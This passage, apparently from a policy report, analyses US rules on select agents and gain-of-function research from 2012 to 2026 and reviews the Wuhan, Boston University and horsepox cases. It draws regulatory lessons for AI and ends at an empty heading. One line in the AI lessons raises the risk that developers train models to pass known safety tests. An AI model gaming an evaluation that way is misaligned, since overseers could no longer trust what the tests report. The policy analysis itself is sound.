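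A suspension shows that inspectors found a serious violation, but not that an accident or theft would otherwise have followed. To help fill this gap, Anderson-Samways and Acharya interviewed three former CDC officials with long experience as inspectors, who thought the registration process worked. These officials know the program well but are not neutral judges of it. According to the program's own report, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers since 2003 and no reported illness among the public. That is encouraging, although such events were probably rare before the rules too.

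The evidence on how much the program hinders research is mixed too. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, more than 20% of select agent researchers said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40% said they had paid for required security upgrades out of research funds. One of the former officials had waited about a year for a colleague's registration. Another knew a professor who avoided select agents because of the regulatory burden. By 2016 there were 13 documented cases of laboratories destroying microbe collections because it was unclear whether the list covered them. Yet a literature review by Morse (2015), which Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite for the survey figures, found contradictory evidence on whether the program had stifled innovation.

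Registrations fell from 286 in May 2016 to 230 at the end of 2024, and 105 organisations withdrew between 2015 and 2024. Those that left in 2024 said they no longer needed to work with select agents. Some organisations may have given up listed agents because of the paperwork, but a decline in scientific interest or funding would produce the same numbers.

### Known hazards and engineered ones

Anderson-Samways and Acharya describe the program as a checklist in two senses. The government lists the dangerous agents, and inspectors check each laboratory against a standard set of requirements for its tier. They contrast this with a risk-based approach like the one in WHO's manual, except that a regulator would assess the risk.

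Anderson-Samways and Acharya think a checklist suits hazards that scientists already understand. Scientists agree that plague is dangerous and broadly agree on how to contain it, so reassessing it laboratory by laboratory would add little. Checklists are also clear and require less expertise from inspectors. In a 2009 survey of US biodefence researchers, 41% preferred the program's clear guidance to the more flexible biosafety manual. Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite this figure cautiously because they could not tell what the other 59% thought.

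A scientist who engineered an unlisted virus to spread more easily would not need to register under the program until someone added the result to the list. Horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists have assembled from synthetic DNA, is not listed. Experts may also disagree about whether a planned experiment would produce something dangerous, and a yes-or-no list cannot reflect that doubt. The restricted experiments are a partial exception, but they mostly concern agents already listed.

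One remedy is to regulate microbes by their dangerous properties instead of their names. In 2010, a National Research Council committee examined one version of this, in which regulators would predict from a microbe's genetic sequence how harmful it would be. The committee thought that predictions reliable enough for regulation were decades away, and perhaps more than a century, partly because danger also depends on things outside the microbe, such as whether a treatment exists. It also warned that a tool for predicting virulence could help someone design a virulent microbe. As a more modest step, it suggested a database of worrying sequences, marked with a "yellow flag".

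Later reviews, including those by a 2015 government committee and by Burnett, Gribble and colleagues (2016) in *Biological Select Agents and Toxins*, also encouraged a more risk-based approach. Most of this advice concerned how to oversee agents already on the list. One of the former officials said bolder reform had stalled because inspectors and laboratory staff doubted that they had the expertise to assess risk, and because CDC feared liability if it misjudged a risk. Anderson-Samways and Acharya present this as one person's impression.

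Canada combines the two approaches. It requires a licence for work with human pathogens and toxins in general, and it applies stricter rules to a list of especially dangerous agents, which covers only about 0.2% of regulated laboratory work. To get a licence, a research laboratory must submit a plan for managing its risks, including the risk that its research could be misused. Staff must also tell the licence holder and biosafety officer about work that could make a pathogen more virulent or easier to spread. A Canadian laboratory that engineers an unlisted pathogen is therefore already regulated, whereas a US one may be outside the select agent program and, if it takes no federal money, outside the other federal policies too.

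Anderson-Samways and Acharya judge the Canadian system better at handling unfamiliar risks. They compare the rules as written and give no figures for accidents or refused licences in Canada, and the interviewee who praised the system had never worked there. A 2022 paper in *Science* that they cite says only that Canada's rules address "key elements" of the problem.

Canada's approach also fixes a different problem from the one at Dugway. Anthrax was on the US list, and the mistake was about whether particular batches were still live. A wider list or a broader licence would not have corrected it, but a rule requiring independent testing might have.

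### The lessons for AI

In an editorial note, *Catching bugs* separates evidence about the program from tentative recommendations on AI. It acknowledges that some of the lessons are proposals AI experts already favoured or general points about regulation, and do not come from the program.

| Lesson for AI | Evidence from biosafety | Authors' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| License the development of the riskiest models, before anyone releases them | The program licenses research itself, and has suspended or revoked registrations | That a licence would work similarly for AI |
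| Let federal inspectors do the core work, with outside advice | Most laboratory staff whom GAO interviewed thought inspectors had suitable expertise, but internal reviews found uneven skills | That government could train AI inspectors to the same standard, although hiring them may be harder |
| Combine checklists with case-by-case assessment | The US list misses most engineered agents, and Canada's rules combine both approaches | That the combination would produce better results |
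| Keep safety tests private and change them often | Unannounced inspections found more high-risk violations | That developers would otherwise train models to pass |
| Slow or pause development if nobody can assess the risk | The 2010 committee could not find a reliable way to predict virulence | That AI capabilities are similarly hard to predict |

The licensing lesson is the best supported, at least as a precedent. It shows that the US government can require permission for research as well as for products, and can withdraw it. Anderson-Samways and Acharya would require such licences only for the highest-risk models, to avoid stifling innovation and entrenching the leading companies. They note that Congress created the licences for biological research only after terrorist incidents, and suggest that AI might need a comparable "warning shot".

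The case for a pause depends on a weaker comparison. The committee considered whether regulators could judge a microbe from its genetic sequence. A regulator can ask for tests on a finished AI model before the public uses it, but nobody can ethically test whether a new virus spreads between people. The comparison is better for decisions made before training, when there is no model to test.

Keeping tests private, as they advise, would make it harder for developers to know in advance what the rules required and for outsiders to judge whether a regulator's tests were any good. They do not discuss these drawbacks much. GAO could find the 11 missing incidents because it had access to the program's database.

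## Rules for dual-use research from 2012 to 2026

US rules for dual-use research depend on what an experiment might do to a microbe, whereas the select agent rules depend mainly on which microbe a laboratory holds. The dual-use rules cover gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent new or stronger properties. They are conditions of federal funding, so a laboratory that takes no federal money is largely exempt. Officials have redefined the top tier five times since 2012, and an experiment left out of one definition could be banned under another.

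### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The first policy, of March 2012, followed an outcry over experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. It told federal agencies to search the projects they funded for "dual use research of concern", which had to meet three conditions. The project had to involve at least one of 15 agents and toxins, among them the Ebola virus, the plague bacterium and dangerous strains of bird flu. Reviewers also had to expect at least one of seven effects:

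- making the agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity or a vaccine's protection without a clinical or agricultural justification
- making the agent resist useful drugs or other treatments, or evade detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that no longer exists in nature

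Finally, reviewers had to judge that someone could directly misapply the results to pose a significant threat, with broad consequences for public health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

A project in this tier could usually continue. The funding agency and the researchers agreed on a plan to reduce the risk, which might include extra safeguards or care over what the researchers published.

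A second policy, in September 2014, kept the same test but had research institutions make the first decision. Scientists had to alert their employer if a project raised concerns, and the employer had to evaluate it and report to the government or risk losing federal money. Officials had recently checked a few hundred projects that involved the 15 agents and found that only a handful met the other two conditions, according to Medical Xpress (2014). The list kept the number of projects to review manageable, but it excluded experiments on any other agent, whatever their effect.

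### A pause, then a test without a list

In October 2014, a few months after the anthrax accident at CDC, the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function studies of influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause covered research that made these viruses more pathogenic or helped them spread among mammals through respiratory droplets, according to CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*. Studies of natural strains could continue unless researchers had reason to expect either effect. Newsday reported that officials asked scientists with other funding to stop voluntarily.

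The 2014 list was much shorter than the one from 2012, but projects that met its test received no funding, whereas the 2012 rules had only required a plan.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". It had no list of agents. A potential pandemic pathogen had to be likely to meet both parts of a test:

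- It was highly transmissible and capable of wide and uncontrollable spread among people.
- It was highly virulent and would cause significant illness or death in people.

A pathogen counted as "enhanced" if someone had increased its transmissibility or virulence. Natural strains and some work on disease surveillance and vaccines did not count. If NIH expected a project to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, it referred the proposal to a department panel that advised on whether to fund it. Klotz and Koblentz, two members of an arms control group's scientific panel, thought the principles were reasonable but said the department could strengthen the review process.

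By early 2023 the panel had reviewed only three projects. The definition of research that needed review was narrow, since few experiments are likely to produce a virus that is both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. The panel also saw only the projects that NIH staff sent it. The low count could mean that dangerous projects were rare or that staff did not recognise them, and the dispute over bat coronavirus research in Wuhan was partly about whether staff had failed to recognise dangerous work.

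### The two categories of 2024

In May 2024 the White House combined the earlier rules into one policy with two categories.

Category 1 expanded the 2012 test and raised the number of effects from seven to nine. It covered all select agents, all risk group 4 pathogens, many in risk group 3, and some other agents that scientists should handle at BSL-3 or BSL-4. A project still qualified only if reviewers judged that its results could be misused to pose a significant threat. The institution and the funding agency would oversee these projects, which could go ahead under a plan to reduce their risks.

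Category 2 was the successor to the 2017 framework. It applied if researchers could reasonably expect all of the following:

- The work would involve or produce a pathogen likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause moderate to severe disease or death.
- The work would make the pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity in people, or would recreate or use an extinct one.
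- The result might pose a significant threat to public health, the capacity of health systems or national security.

These projects would also need a department-level review. The threshold of "moderate to severe" disease was lower than the 2017 threshold of "highly virulent", so the top tier covered more research. Federal money could not fund either category in seven countries of concern, including China, Russia and Iran (West and Bohn, 2025, *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*).

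Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's oversight as too weak, gave the policy an A minus in an interview with The New York Times (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He found it clearer and more specific than the old guidance, but was disappointed that the government would not give the public detailed information about risky projects.

### Executive Order 14292

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told officials to replace the policy within 120 days, but they took more than 14 months.

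The order defined "dangerous gain-of-function research" as work on an infectious agent or toxin that seeks or achieves any of seven effects and could have significant societal consequences. The effects were almost the same as in 2012, but the order dropped the list of agents and the exception for immunity research with a clinical or agricultural justification. Federal funding for such research would stop until the new policy was ready.

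NIH withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy on May 7. Universities had already prepared to comply with the 2024 rules, but by May 9 no other federal agency had told institutions how it would apply the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). On June 18 NIH gave its grantees until June 30 to find any qualifying projects NIH had missed.

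The definition affected a lot of tuberculosis research. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them related to tuberculosis. In a letter obtained by the journal Science, NIH flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Tuberculosis bacteria were not among the 15 agents of 2012. Research on them was probably affected so often because drug resistance is one of the seven effects and also one of the main problems in treating the disease.

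NIH staff disagreed about how to apply the definition. The institute that funds most infectious disease research identified projects that could fall under it, judged which ones did, and submitted a shorter list. NIH's leadership called this inappropriate and ordered staff to submit the full list for a pause, according to an agency post reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. The leadership's reading included any project that might qualify, even those the specialists had already cleared.

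GAO describes a Senate bill to ban federal research grants to institutions that make certain pathogens more infectious or harmful, and two bills to create an independent board that would approve funding for high-risk research. The July 2026 policy adopted versions of both the ban and the board without a statute, so a later administration could undo it as easily as the current one undid the 2024 policy.

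### The policy of July 20, 2026

The new policy, which ASPR published, divides the research it covers into four categories:

| Category | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research, which seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven effects and could have significant negative consequences for society | Prohibited |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research, which could potentially have one of the effects and such consequences | Allowed only after an independent board reviews it |
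| Research in a country of concern, or abroad by a person or institution of concern | Prohibited |
| Other research abroad that could reasonably threaten health or security, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after the funding agency assesses the threat and the institution's oversight |

The new policy keeps the list of effects that officials wrote in 2012 but now applies it to nearly any microbe or toxin that can harm a person, animal or plant. The definition can therefore cover things that no list of known agents could include. One example in the policy is the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules. The text describes the change as "a shift from the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach", which is only partly accurate, because the 2017 framework had already done without a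 list of agents and the new policy still relies on a list of effects.

Much now depends on the phrase "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity. Harmful information can also count. Unlike California's AI law, the policy sets no numerical thresholds.

Before applying for funding, the principal investigator must decide whether the project is dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and attest to the answer in writing. The institution must attest that the answer is correct. If the project might qualify, an internal review body with at least five members helps the investigator weigh its risks and benefits. Proposals that the funding agency is seriously considering then go to a single government-wide board, which should make its recommendation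 within 90 days, or within 30 days in a declared emergency or for research critical to national security.

The board is "independent" in that its members must have no conflicts of interest, but federal agencies set it up, and officials serve on it alongside outside experts. It must publish an annual report on its recommendations, which provides some of the transparency that Lipsitch wanted in 2024.

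Most projects will never reach the board because their investigators will attest that they do not qualify. The board may audit a random sample of up to 25% of these negative attestations each year, but it could audit none and still comply. Even if it audited the full 25%, a false attestation would have a 75% chance of not being audited in any one year. NIH alone considers thousands of proposals annually, and the auditors would also be reviewing the difficult cases.

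The penalties are heavier than before. Investigators and institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The penalties cover failing to recognise and report an unexpected result as well as lying. Grant agreements must also state that compliance matters to the government's decision to pay. This is meant to bring violations under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from those who defraud it.

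The ban does not cover privately funded research. An institution that takes federal life sciences money must still check all its research against the definitions and report qualifying private projects every year. Institutions with no federal money are only encouraged to follow the rules, although refusing may count against them if they later apply for funding. According to the policy, stopping all research that meets the definitions would require further legislation.

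Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. Researchers may develop software or use it to design a new biological agent without breaching the ban, but the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. The White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. The administration chose monitoring over a ban on funding for biological research that uses AI, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. Controlling only the laboratory step works if the designer needs a federally funded laboratory to make the agent, but someone could take a design from an exempt project to a private laboratory outside the policy.

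Counting from July 20, agencies had until October 18 to create the board and until November 17 to publish guidance and the lists of people and institutions of concern. It is unclear whether they met any of these deadlines. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School still had the policy on the watchlist in *Immediate*, its running list of regulatory changes, and advised institutions to keep monitoring agency guidance. Institutions have until January 16, 2027 to set up their review bodies.

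NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects on hold until both the guidance and the review system exist. Because of the delay, a project suspended in mid-2025 could go well over a year without a decision on whether it was dangerous.

### One project under four tests

Suppose a federally funded university wants to make an animal virus spread more easily. The virus is not on any government list and has no assigned risk group or recommended containment level. The table shows the tier each policy would give the project, first if the altered virus would spread only among animals, and then if it would probably spread widely among people and make many of them seriously ill.

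| Policy | Spreads only among animals | Would probably cause a severe human pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | No tier | No tier |
| 2017 | No tier | Review by the health department before funding |
| 2024 | No tier | Category 2, with review at department level |
| 2026 | Banned if it could do significant harm to farming, trade or the environment, otherwise no tier | Banned |

The 2012 policy would have missed a project that was likely to cause a pandemic, because the virus was not on its list. The 2017 and 2024 tests correct this error, but they require someone to predict how an altered animal virus would behave in people, which nobody can do reliably.

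The 2026 policy covers the most, partly because it also protects animals and the economy. It makes prediction easier in one respect, because the researchers intend to make the virus more transmissible. The project therefore "seeks" one of the seven effects, and nobody has to estimate whether it will succeed. If the consequences could be significant, the project goes straight from no tier to a ban.

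The "potential" category would be of little use to this project, because it suits experiments with another aim that might have a listed effect by accident. However, the researchers could work with their institution to redesign the experiment and remove the danger, which the policy encourages.

### Defenders and critics of the 2026 policy

NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, presented the policy as the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. In The Wall Street Journal, he argued that some research is too risky to pursue, that the whole biomedical enterprise must monitor its risks, and that scientists, institutions and funders must answer for their judgements. ASPR also claims that the policy replaces several complex and subjective ones with a single clear standard.

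The argument from risk is stronger. An engineered virus that escapes could harm people in every country, and no later penalty would undo the harm, so a funder has good reason to refuse some experiments even if scientists would learn from them. The older policies also had gaps, as the hypothetical project shows.

The claim that the new U.S. rules on risky pathogen research provide clarity is weak, and people on both sides of the debate doubt it. Lipsitch, who has campaigned for stricter controls, said the policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive, depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is "intended to put a chill" on all research related to infectious disease. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes them both.

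The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) found the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research "ambiguous as written". ASM (2026) also objects that the policy combines broad definitions with a high penalty and could end research that the country needs for future outbreaks. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in facilities and training to make such research safe instead of risking a prohibition.

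The wording supports the ASM's complaint. A project is banned if it has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of the effects, but it counts as only potentially dangerous if experts would expect the effect with a "non-trivial likelihood". Many real experiments would fall between those two thresholds. The policy also says that it does not prohibit essential medical products and that reviewers should weigh the benefits of work towards vaccines and treatments, but it does not define "essential" or explain how much benefit would be enough.

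Gronvall's claim about the government's intentions is harder to support than a claim about the policy's effects. An investigator who wrongly attests that a project is safe risks losing federal funding for five years, while one who reports a doubtful project faces months of review. Cautious scientists will therefore report too many projects or avoid subjects that might need reporting, while reckless ones may decide that an audit is unlikely. The agencies could reduce the problem by adding worked examples to their guidance, especially for tuberculosis and other diseases where studying drug resistance is routine.

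### What became of the lower category

Category 1 of the 2024 policy, which covered research that reviewers considered worrying but worth doing under supervision, has no direct successor. NIH withdrew its instructions the day after they were due to take effect, so nobody learned how well the category would work at its new size.

The 2026 policy treats the projects that the earlier policy would have covered in three ways. Projects that could have significant consequences and carry a substantial risk of one of the seven effects lose federal funding. If the effect is possible but less likely, the project goes to the board. Projects whose consequences would not be "significant" are outside the policy, even if the researchers deliberately make a microbe more harmful.

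Unlike Category 1, which was for hazards of moderate size, the board's queue is for projects that may or may not belong in the top tier. The review is meant to make sure that a project is not dangerous gain-of-function research, and the policy specifies that a risk mitigation plan is not a way to allow such research. The queue is like a middle tier in one sense, because a project that passes review carries continuing duties. Its institution must check at least once a year that the researchers are following the agreed plan, the funding agency must approve any changes, and work must stop if the risk rises.

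A ban and a review queue therefore provide a middle tier for uncertain cases but none for moderate hazards. If an experiment would make a microbe somewhat more harmful, enough to worry a local hospital but not to strain a health system, reviewers might be certain of the degree of harm and still have no category for the experiment.

Other rules, such as the select agent program's special approvals and the committee review in NIH's draft biosafety policy, would cover some of these experiments. But biosafety committees mainly consider whether a laboratory can contain a microbe safely. They focus less on whether someone could misuse the published results, which was the concern that led to the 2012 policy.

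## Four disputed cases: Wuhan, Boston, horsepox and Reedley

US rules on dangerous research usually leave the first judgement about a project to the people who run it or pay for it. The four projects below all ended up outside the strictest tier. Most of the evidence suggests that this happened because people disagreed about what a rule meant, or because the rules had gaps that left a project out without anyone trying to avoid them, though critics have described some of the projects as evasion.

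| Case | Rule that might have applied | Who decided that it did not | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan grant, 2014–2019 | The 2014 funding pause, then the 2017 framework | The funder | It did not expect the viruses to become more dangerous |
| Boston University, 2022 | The 2017 framework | The university | It had used its own money and thought the virus was no more dangerous |
| Horsepox, published in 2018 | US dual-use policies | Nobody had to decide | Private money, a Canadian laboratory and an unlisted virus |
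| Reedley, discovered in 2022 | The select agent rules | Nobody, until inspectors arrived | No listed agent identified and no federal money |

### The Wuhan grant

In May 2014 the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most research on infections, awarded EcoHealth Alliance a grant to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would infect humans. EcoHealth, a New York nonprofit that studied how diseases pass from wildlife to people, gave some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Five months after the award, the White House announced its pause on gain-of-function funding.

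The *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025) from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, describes what happened next. In May 2016 NIAID read EcoHealth's progress report and warned that the work might fall under the pause. EcoHealth replied that its planned hybrid coronaviruses were highly unlikely to be able to cause disease, and offered to stop if any grew much better than expected. In July NIAID ruled that the pause did not apply, but it made the offer a condition. If a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as its parent strain, EcoHealth had to stop all experiments with it and send the data to NIAID and the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee.

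The ruling may have come after some of the work. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an account of released emails by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, reports that scientists in Wuhan made two hybrids in September 2015, about nine months before EcoHealth told NIAID. It also describes the NIH committee's discussion of the plan as informal.

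NIAID applied its own condition inconsistently. It mistakenly left the condition out of the 2017 award notice, then restored a weaker version in 2018 that required EcoHealth to notify NIAID immediately but no longer required it to stop. In July 2018 NIAID checked the grant against the new framework for enhanced potential pandemic pathogens and again decided that the department did not need to review it. When NIAID renewed the grant in 2019, it judged that the framework did not cover the new work either and dropped the condition.

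### The late report and the audit

EcoHealth did not submit its report on the fifth year of the grant until August 3, 2021, though it was due at the end of September 2019. NIH staff then found evidence that a hybrid had exceeded the tenfold limit, and said EcoHealth should have told them immediately.

EcoHealth answered that it had already described the experiment in its fourth-year report, in April 2018. NIH thought the two reports more likely described different experiments, and in November 2021 it asked for the Wuhan institute's laboratory notebooks to settle the question. The institute never supplied them.

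EcoHealth also said that NIH's online system had locked it out when it tried to file the report. NIH's computer logs showed no lockout, and showed that EcoHealth had used the system on 72 days between July 2019 and July 2021. In an October 2021 email, EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, gave a different reason, writing that once NIH had renewed the grant, "we assumed we didn't need to" file.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit of three NIH awards to EcoHealth worth about $8 million, faults both the funder and the grantee. HHS requires its agencies to follow up on a missing report within 30 days, but the auditors found no sign that NIH had asked for EcoHealth's until July 2021. They agreed with NIH that mentioning a result in an annual report is not "immediate notification", but found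 no evidence that NIH had ever explained how, or how quickly, EcoHealth should give notice.

NIAID referred none of the three awards to the department's review panel, although its own procedure told staff to "err on the side of inclusion" when deciding whether a project needed a closer look. The auditors recommended that NIH check whether staff were following that instruction. The auditors did not assess whether NIAID's scientific rulings were correct, which they considered beyond their expertise.

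### Was it gain-of-function research?

Scientists disagreed publicly about whether the Wuhan research was gain-of-function. Roll Call's *Experts weigh in on risky Wuhan study that Fauci, Paul debated* (2021) quotes one expert who called it "unequivocally" gain-of-function. Others disputed this or thought it was hard to know, partly because little was known about the viruses. David Relman of Stanford University considered some of the institute's published experiments particularly risky but did not claim they had caused the pandemic.

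Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The 2014 pause covered only work that researchers had reason to expect would produce a more dangerous virus. The broad sense of "gain-of-function" covers much more. At a 2024 hearing, the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic accused Daszak of shifting between definitions to deny that EcoHealth had done gain-of-function work. But the narrower definition was the legally relevant one, and the funder had applied it in writing.

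Even if a hybrid did grow more than ten times as well as its parent, that would not prove that NIAID should have expected it in 2016. NIAID's July 2018 ruling is harder to defend. EcoHealth had filed its fourth-year report about three months earlier, and Democratic staff on the House subcommittee later concluded that the growth described in that report and in the fifth-year report arguably passed the limit. If they are right, NIAID already had a warning when it confirmed that no further review was needed.

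The evidence against EcoHealth is strongest on its conduct after the experiments. It did not report promptly or press the Wuhan institute hard for the notebooks, and its account of a lockout conflicts with the logs and with Daszak's own email. In its defence, it had suggested a growth limit itself, and its staff had met the institute's scientists at least 20 times between 2014 and 2019. If its claim about the fourth-year report is true, the experiment took place in the year when NIAID had left the condition out of the award notice, although HHS maintains that the condition still applied.

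A funder's rulings are hard to check years later if the records are missing. Ralph Baric, a coronavirus researcher at the University of North Carolina who collaborated with the Wuhan institute, described one such problem in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Transcribed Interview of Dr. Ralph Baric* (2026). According to the committee's summary, NIH officials asked him in February 2020 for copies of his own research records, which NIH had supposedly reviewed years before, because they "didn't know where the documents were". His testimony concerns his research, not EcoHealth's grant, but it suggests that a ruling that keeps a project out of a stricter tier may leave few records.

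### The biosafety level in Wuhan

The grant required the institute to follow the US biosafety manual, and EcoHealth's application said the institute had an accredited BSL-3 laboratory. The institute's leading coronavirus scientist, Shi Zhengli, told the journal Science in 2020 that her group had worked with bat coronaviruses at both BSL-2 and BSL-3, depending on the type of work, as Chinese rules allowed.

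Critics consider BSL-2 too low because SARS-like viruses can spread through the air, the hazard that BSL-3 is designed for. In the institute's defence, no one had shown that most of these bat viruses could infect people, so an assessor judging each virus on the evidence could have chosen BSL-2. The US manual allows that judgement but favours caution with unfamiliar agents, and little was known about newly discovered bat viruses.

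U.S. Right to Know's *Virus hunter at center of ‘lab leak theory’ grilled by congressional committee* reports internal records suggesting that Daszak intended to have risky experiments done in Wuhan at BSL-2 to save money, without telling federal funders. The records concern a different project, which was proposed to a Pentagon research agency and rejected. If the group's reading is right, this is the clearest sign in the Wuhan case of someone planning to use a lower tier for convenience. But it is evidence of an intention in a draft and does not show how the institute carried out the work that NIH paid for.

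NIH did not resolve the question. In July 2020 it cited reports of serious biosafety concerns at the institute and told EcoHealth to arrange an outside inspection, but the institute stopped cooperating after the outbreak.

### Debarment and the origin of Covid-19

In September 2023 HHS barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years, after the institute failed to respond to the proposed ban. In January 2025 it barred EcoHealth and Daszak for five years, according to the House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025). By then EcoHealth had dismissed Daszak, offered to appoint an independent monitor and promised not to conduct or fund research on recombinant viruses. The deciding official thought these steps had come too late to be sincere.

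HHS based the debarment on late reporting, missing records and inaccurate explanations, and did not find that EcoHealth had carried out research under a funding ban. HHS wrote that there was not enough information to say whether EcoHealth had planned the wrongdoing. So the official record supports the claim that EcoHealth was an unreliable grantee, but gives much less support to the claim that it schemed to keep its research out of the stricter tier in 2016, when the funder knew about the hybrids and made the decision.

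None of this settles where Covid-19 came from. According to The Nation, NIH has said that the viruses in the disputed experiments were too genetically distant from SARS-CoV-2 to have caused the pandemic. House Oversight Committee Democrats found it difficult to assess whether the institute's other work played a part.

### Boston University's hybrid virus

On October 14, 2022, scientists at Boston University posted a paper about why the Omicron variant of SARS-CoV-2 caused milder illness than earlier strains. They had made a hybrid that combined Omicron's spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, with the rest of an early strain. The hybrid killed 80% of the mice infected with it, while Omicron killed none and the early strain killed all, according to Gillum and Vogel (2022).

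The hybrid was deadlier than one parent and less deadly than the other, so two very different headlines could both be accurate. A tabloid and several other outlets reported that the university had created a more lethal virus, and the university replied that it had made a less dangerous one.

The work took place in a BSL-3 laboratory. The institution's biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission had both approved it, according to STAT's *BU lab wasn’t required to clear potentially controversial study with NIH*. The question was whether the federal health department also had to review it under the 2017 framework, which applied to research that the department funded.

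Boston University's *NEIDL researchers refute UK article about COVID strain* argues that the university did not need to tell NIAID about the experiments because the university had paid for them itself. NIAID's money had only helped develop tools the researchers used. The university also argues that the research had not made the virus more dangerous.

NIAID was less sure, and Emily Erbelding, who directed its division of microbiology and infectious diseases, said the agency would have wanted to discuss the plans in advance and, if they met the definition, send them to the department for review. Live Science's *Lab-made COVID-19 hybrid sparks controversy*, which quotes her, suggests the confusion arose because the framework concerned viruses that researchers could expect to be dangerous in people, and the Boston scientists may not have thought mice were a close enough guide. The Hill's *NIH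 looking into Boston University’s COVID-19 research* reports that NIAID also said it had neither reviewed the experiments nor issued awards for them.

Neither side's position is unreasonable. The university could argue that the rule depended on the funding source and that it had paid for the experiment from its own budget. But if NIH pays for the tools and the university pays for the experiment, a project can benefit from public money without the duties that usually come with it. Offord reports in *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus* that Ronald Corley, who directed the laboratory, acknowledged to STAT that the guidelines were not completely clear and called it "a murky world".

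On October 20, Lauer (2022), the NIH official in charge of outside grants, asked the university why the paper cited five NIH grants. In his letter, he did not mention the 2017 framework or ask how the university had assessed the danger. Waters (2022), the university's associate provost for research, replied five days later that the paper should not have cited three of the grants, because the research neither arose directly from them nor fell within their scope. The other two had paid for equipment, and she thought it was right to cite them. The university promised to correct the paper and to give its researchers clearer guidance on acknowledgements.

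The correspondence the university published ends without a ruling on whether the experiment needed prior review. Researchers can learn from it when to cite a grant, but not when a grant makes an experiment subject to the safety rules. A university could even conclude that citing fewer grants avoids trouble.

There is little evidence that the university used its own money to avoid review. The paper listed the NIH grants, which would have been strange if the researchers were hiding a connection. New faculty often use university money for early projects, and Waters said the lead scientist was at the beginning of his publishing career there.

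The select agent list did not cover the hybrid either. It includes versions of SARS-CoV-2 to which scientists have added material that makes the original SARS virus more harmful, but the Boston hybrid combined two variants of SARS-CoV-2. If the university's scientists had added such material, they would have needed federal approval regardless of who funded the work.

### Horsepox

In January 2018 Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans reported in the journal PLOS ONE that they had made live horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Noyce and Evans worked at the University of Alberta in Canada. Lederman ran Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a US company that paid for the research and hoped to develop the virus into a smallpox vaccine.

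Horsepox is not known to be a serious threat to people, and it may no longer exist in nature. Critics argued that the paper would make it easier for someone to recreate its relative smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. Evans thought this was already clearly possible and that governments needed to recognise it.

The project fell outside the US rules for several reasons. Horsepox was neither a select agent nor one of the 15 agents in the 2012 dual-use policy. That policy included recreating an extinct agent among its seven effects of concern, but only for the listed agents, so it did not cover the experiment. The project had no federal funding to which an agency could attach conditions, and the laboratory was outside the United States. The 2017 framework came after the scientists had done the work, and it probably would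 not have covered horsepox anyway, because the virus is not highly virulent in people.

The work did receive some oversight. Canada regulates laboratories regardless of who funds them, and Canadian authorities knew about the project. Evans described it to a WHO committee on smallpox research in November 2016, and the committee wrote in its report that the authorities may not have fully appreciated the project's significance. PLOS ONE also sent the paper to its committee on dual-use research, which concluded that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks.

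WHO's committee and the journal's reviewers saw the research only after the virus had been made, so they could advise on publication but not on whether anyone should make it. Canadian regulators could act earlier, but their system is better suited to judging whether a laboratory can handle a virus safely than whether someone could learn from the result how to make a different one.

There is no good evidence that Tonix or Evans arranged the project to avoid American review. Tonix had an ordinary commercial reason to pay for vaccine research, and Evans told WHO about the work more than a year before he published it. The case shows a gap in the rules, and the people involved openly disagreed with their critics about whether that gap mattered.

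### Reedley and Las Vegas

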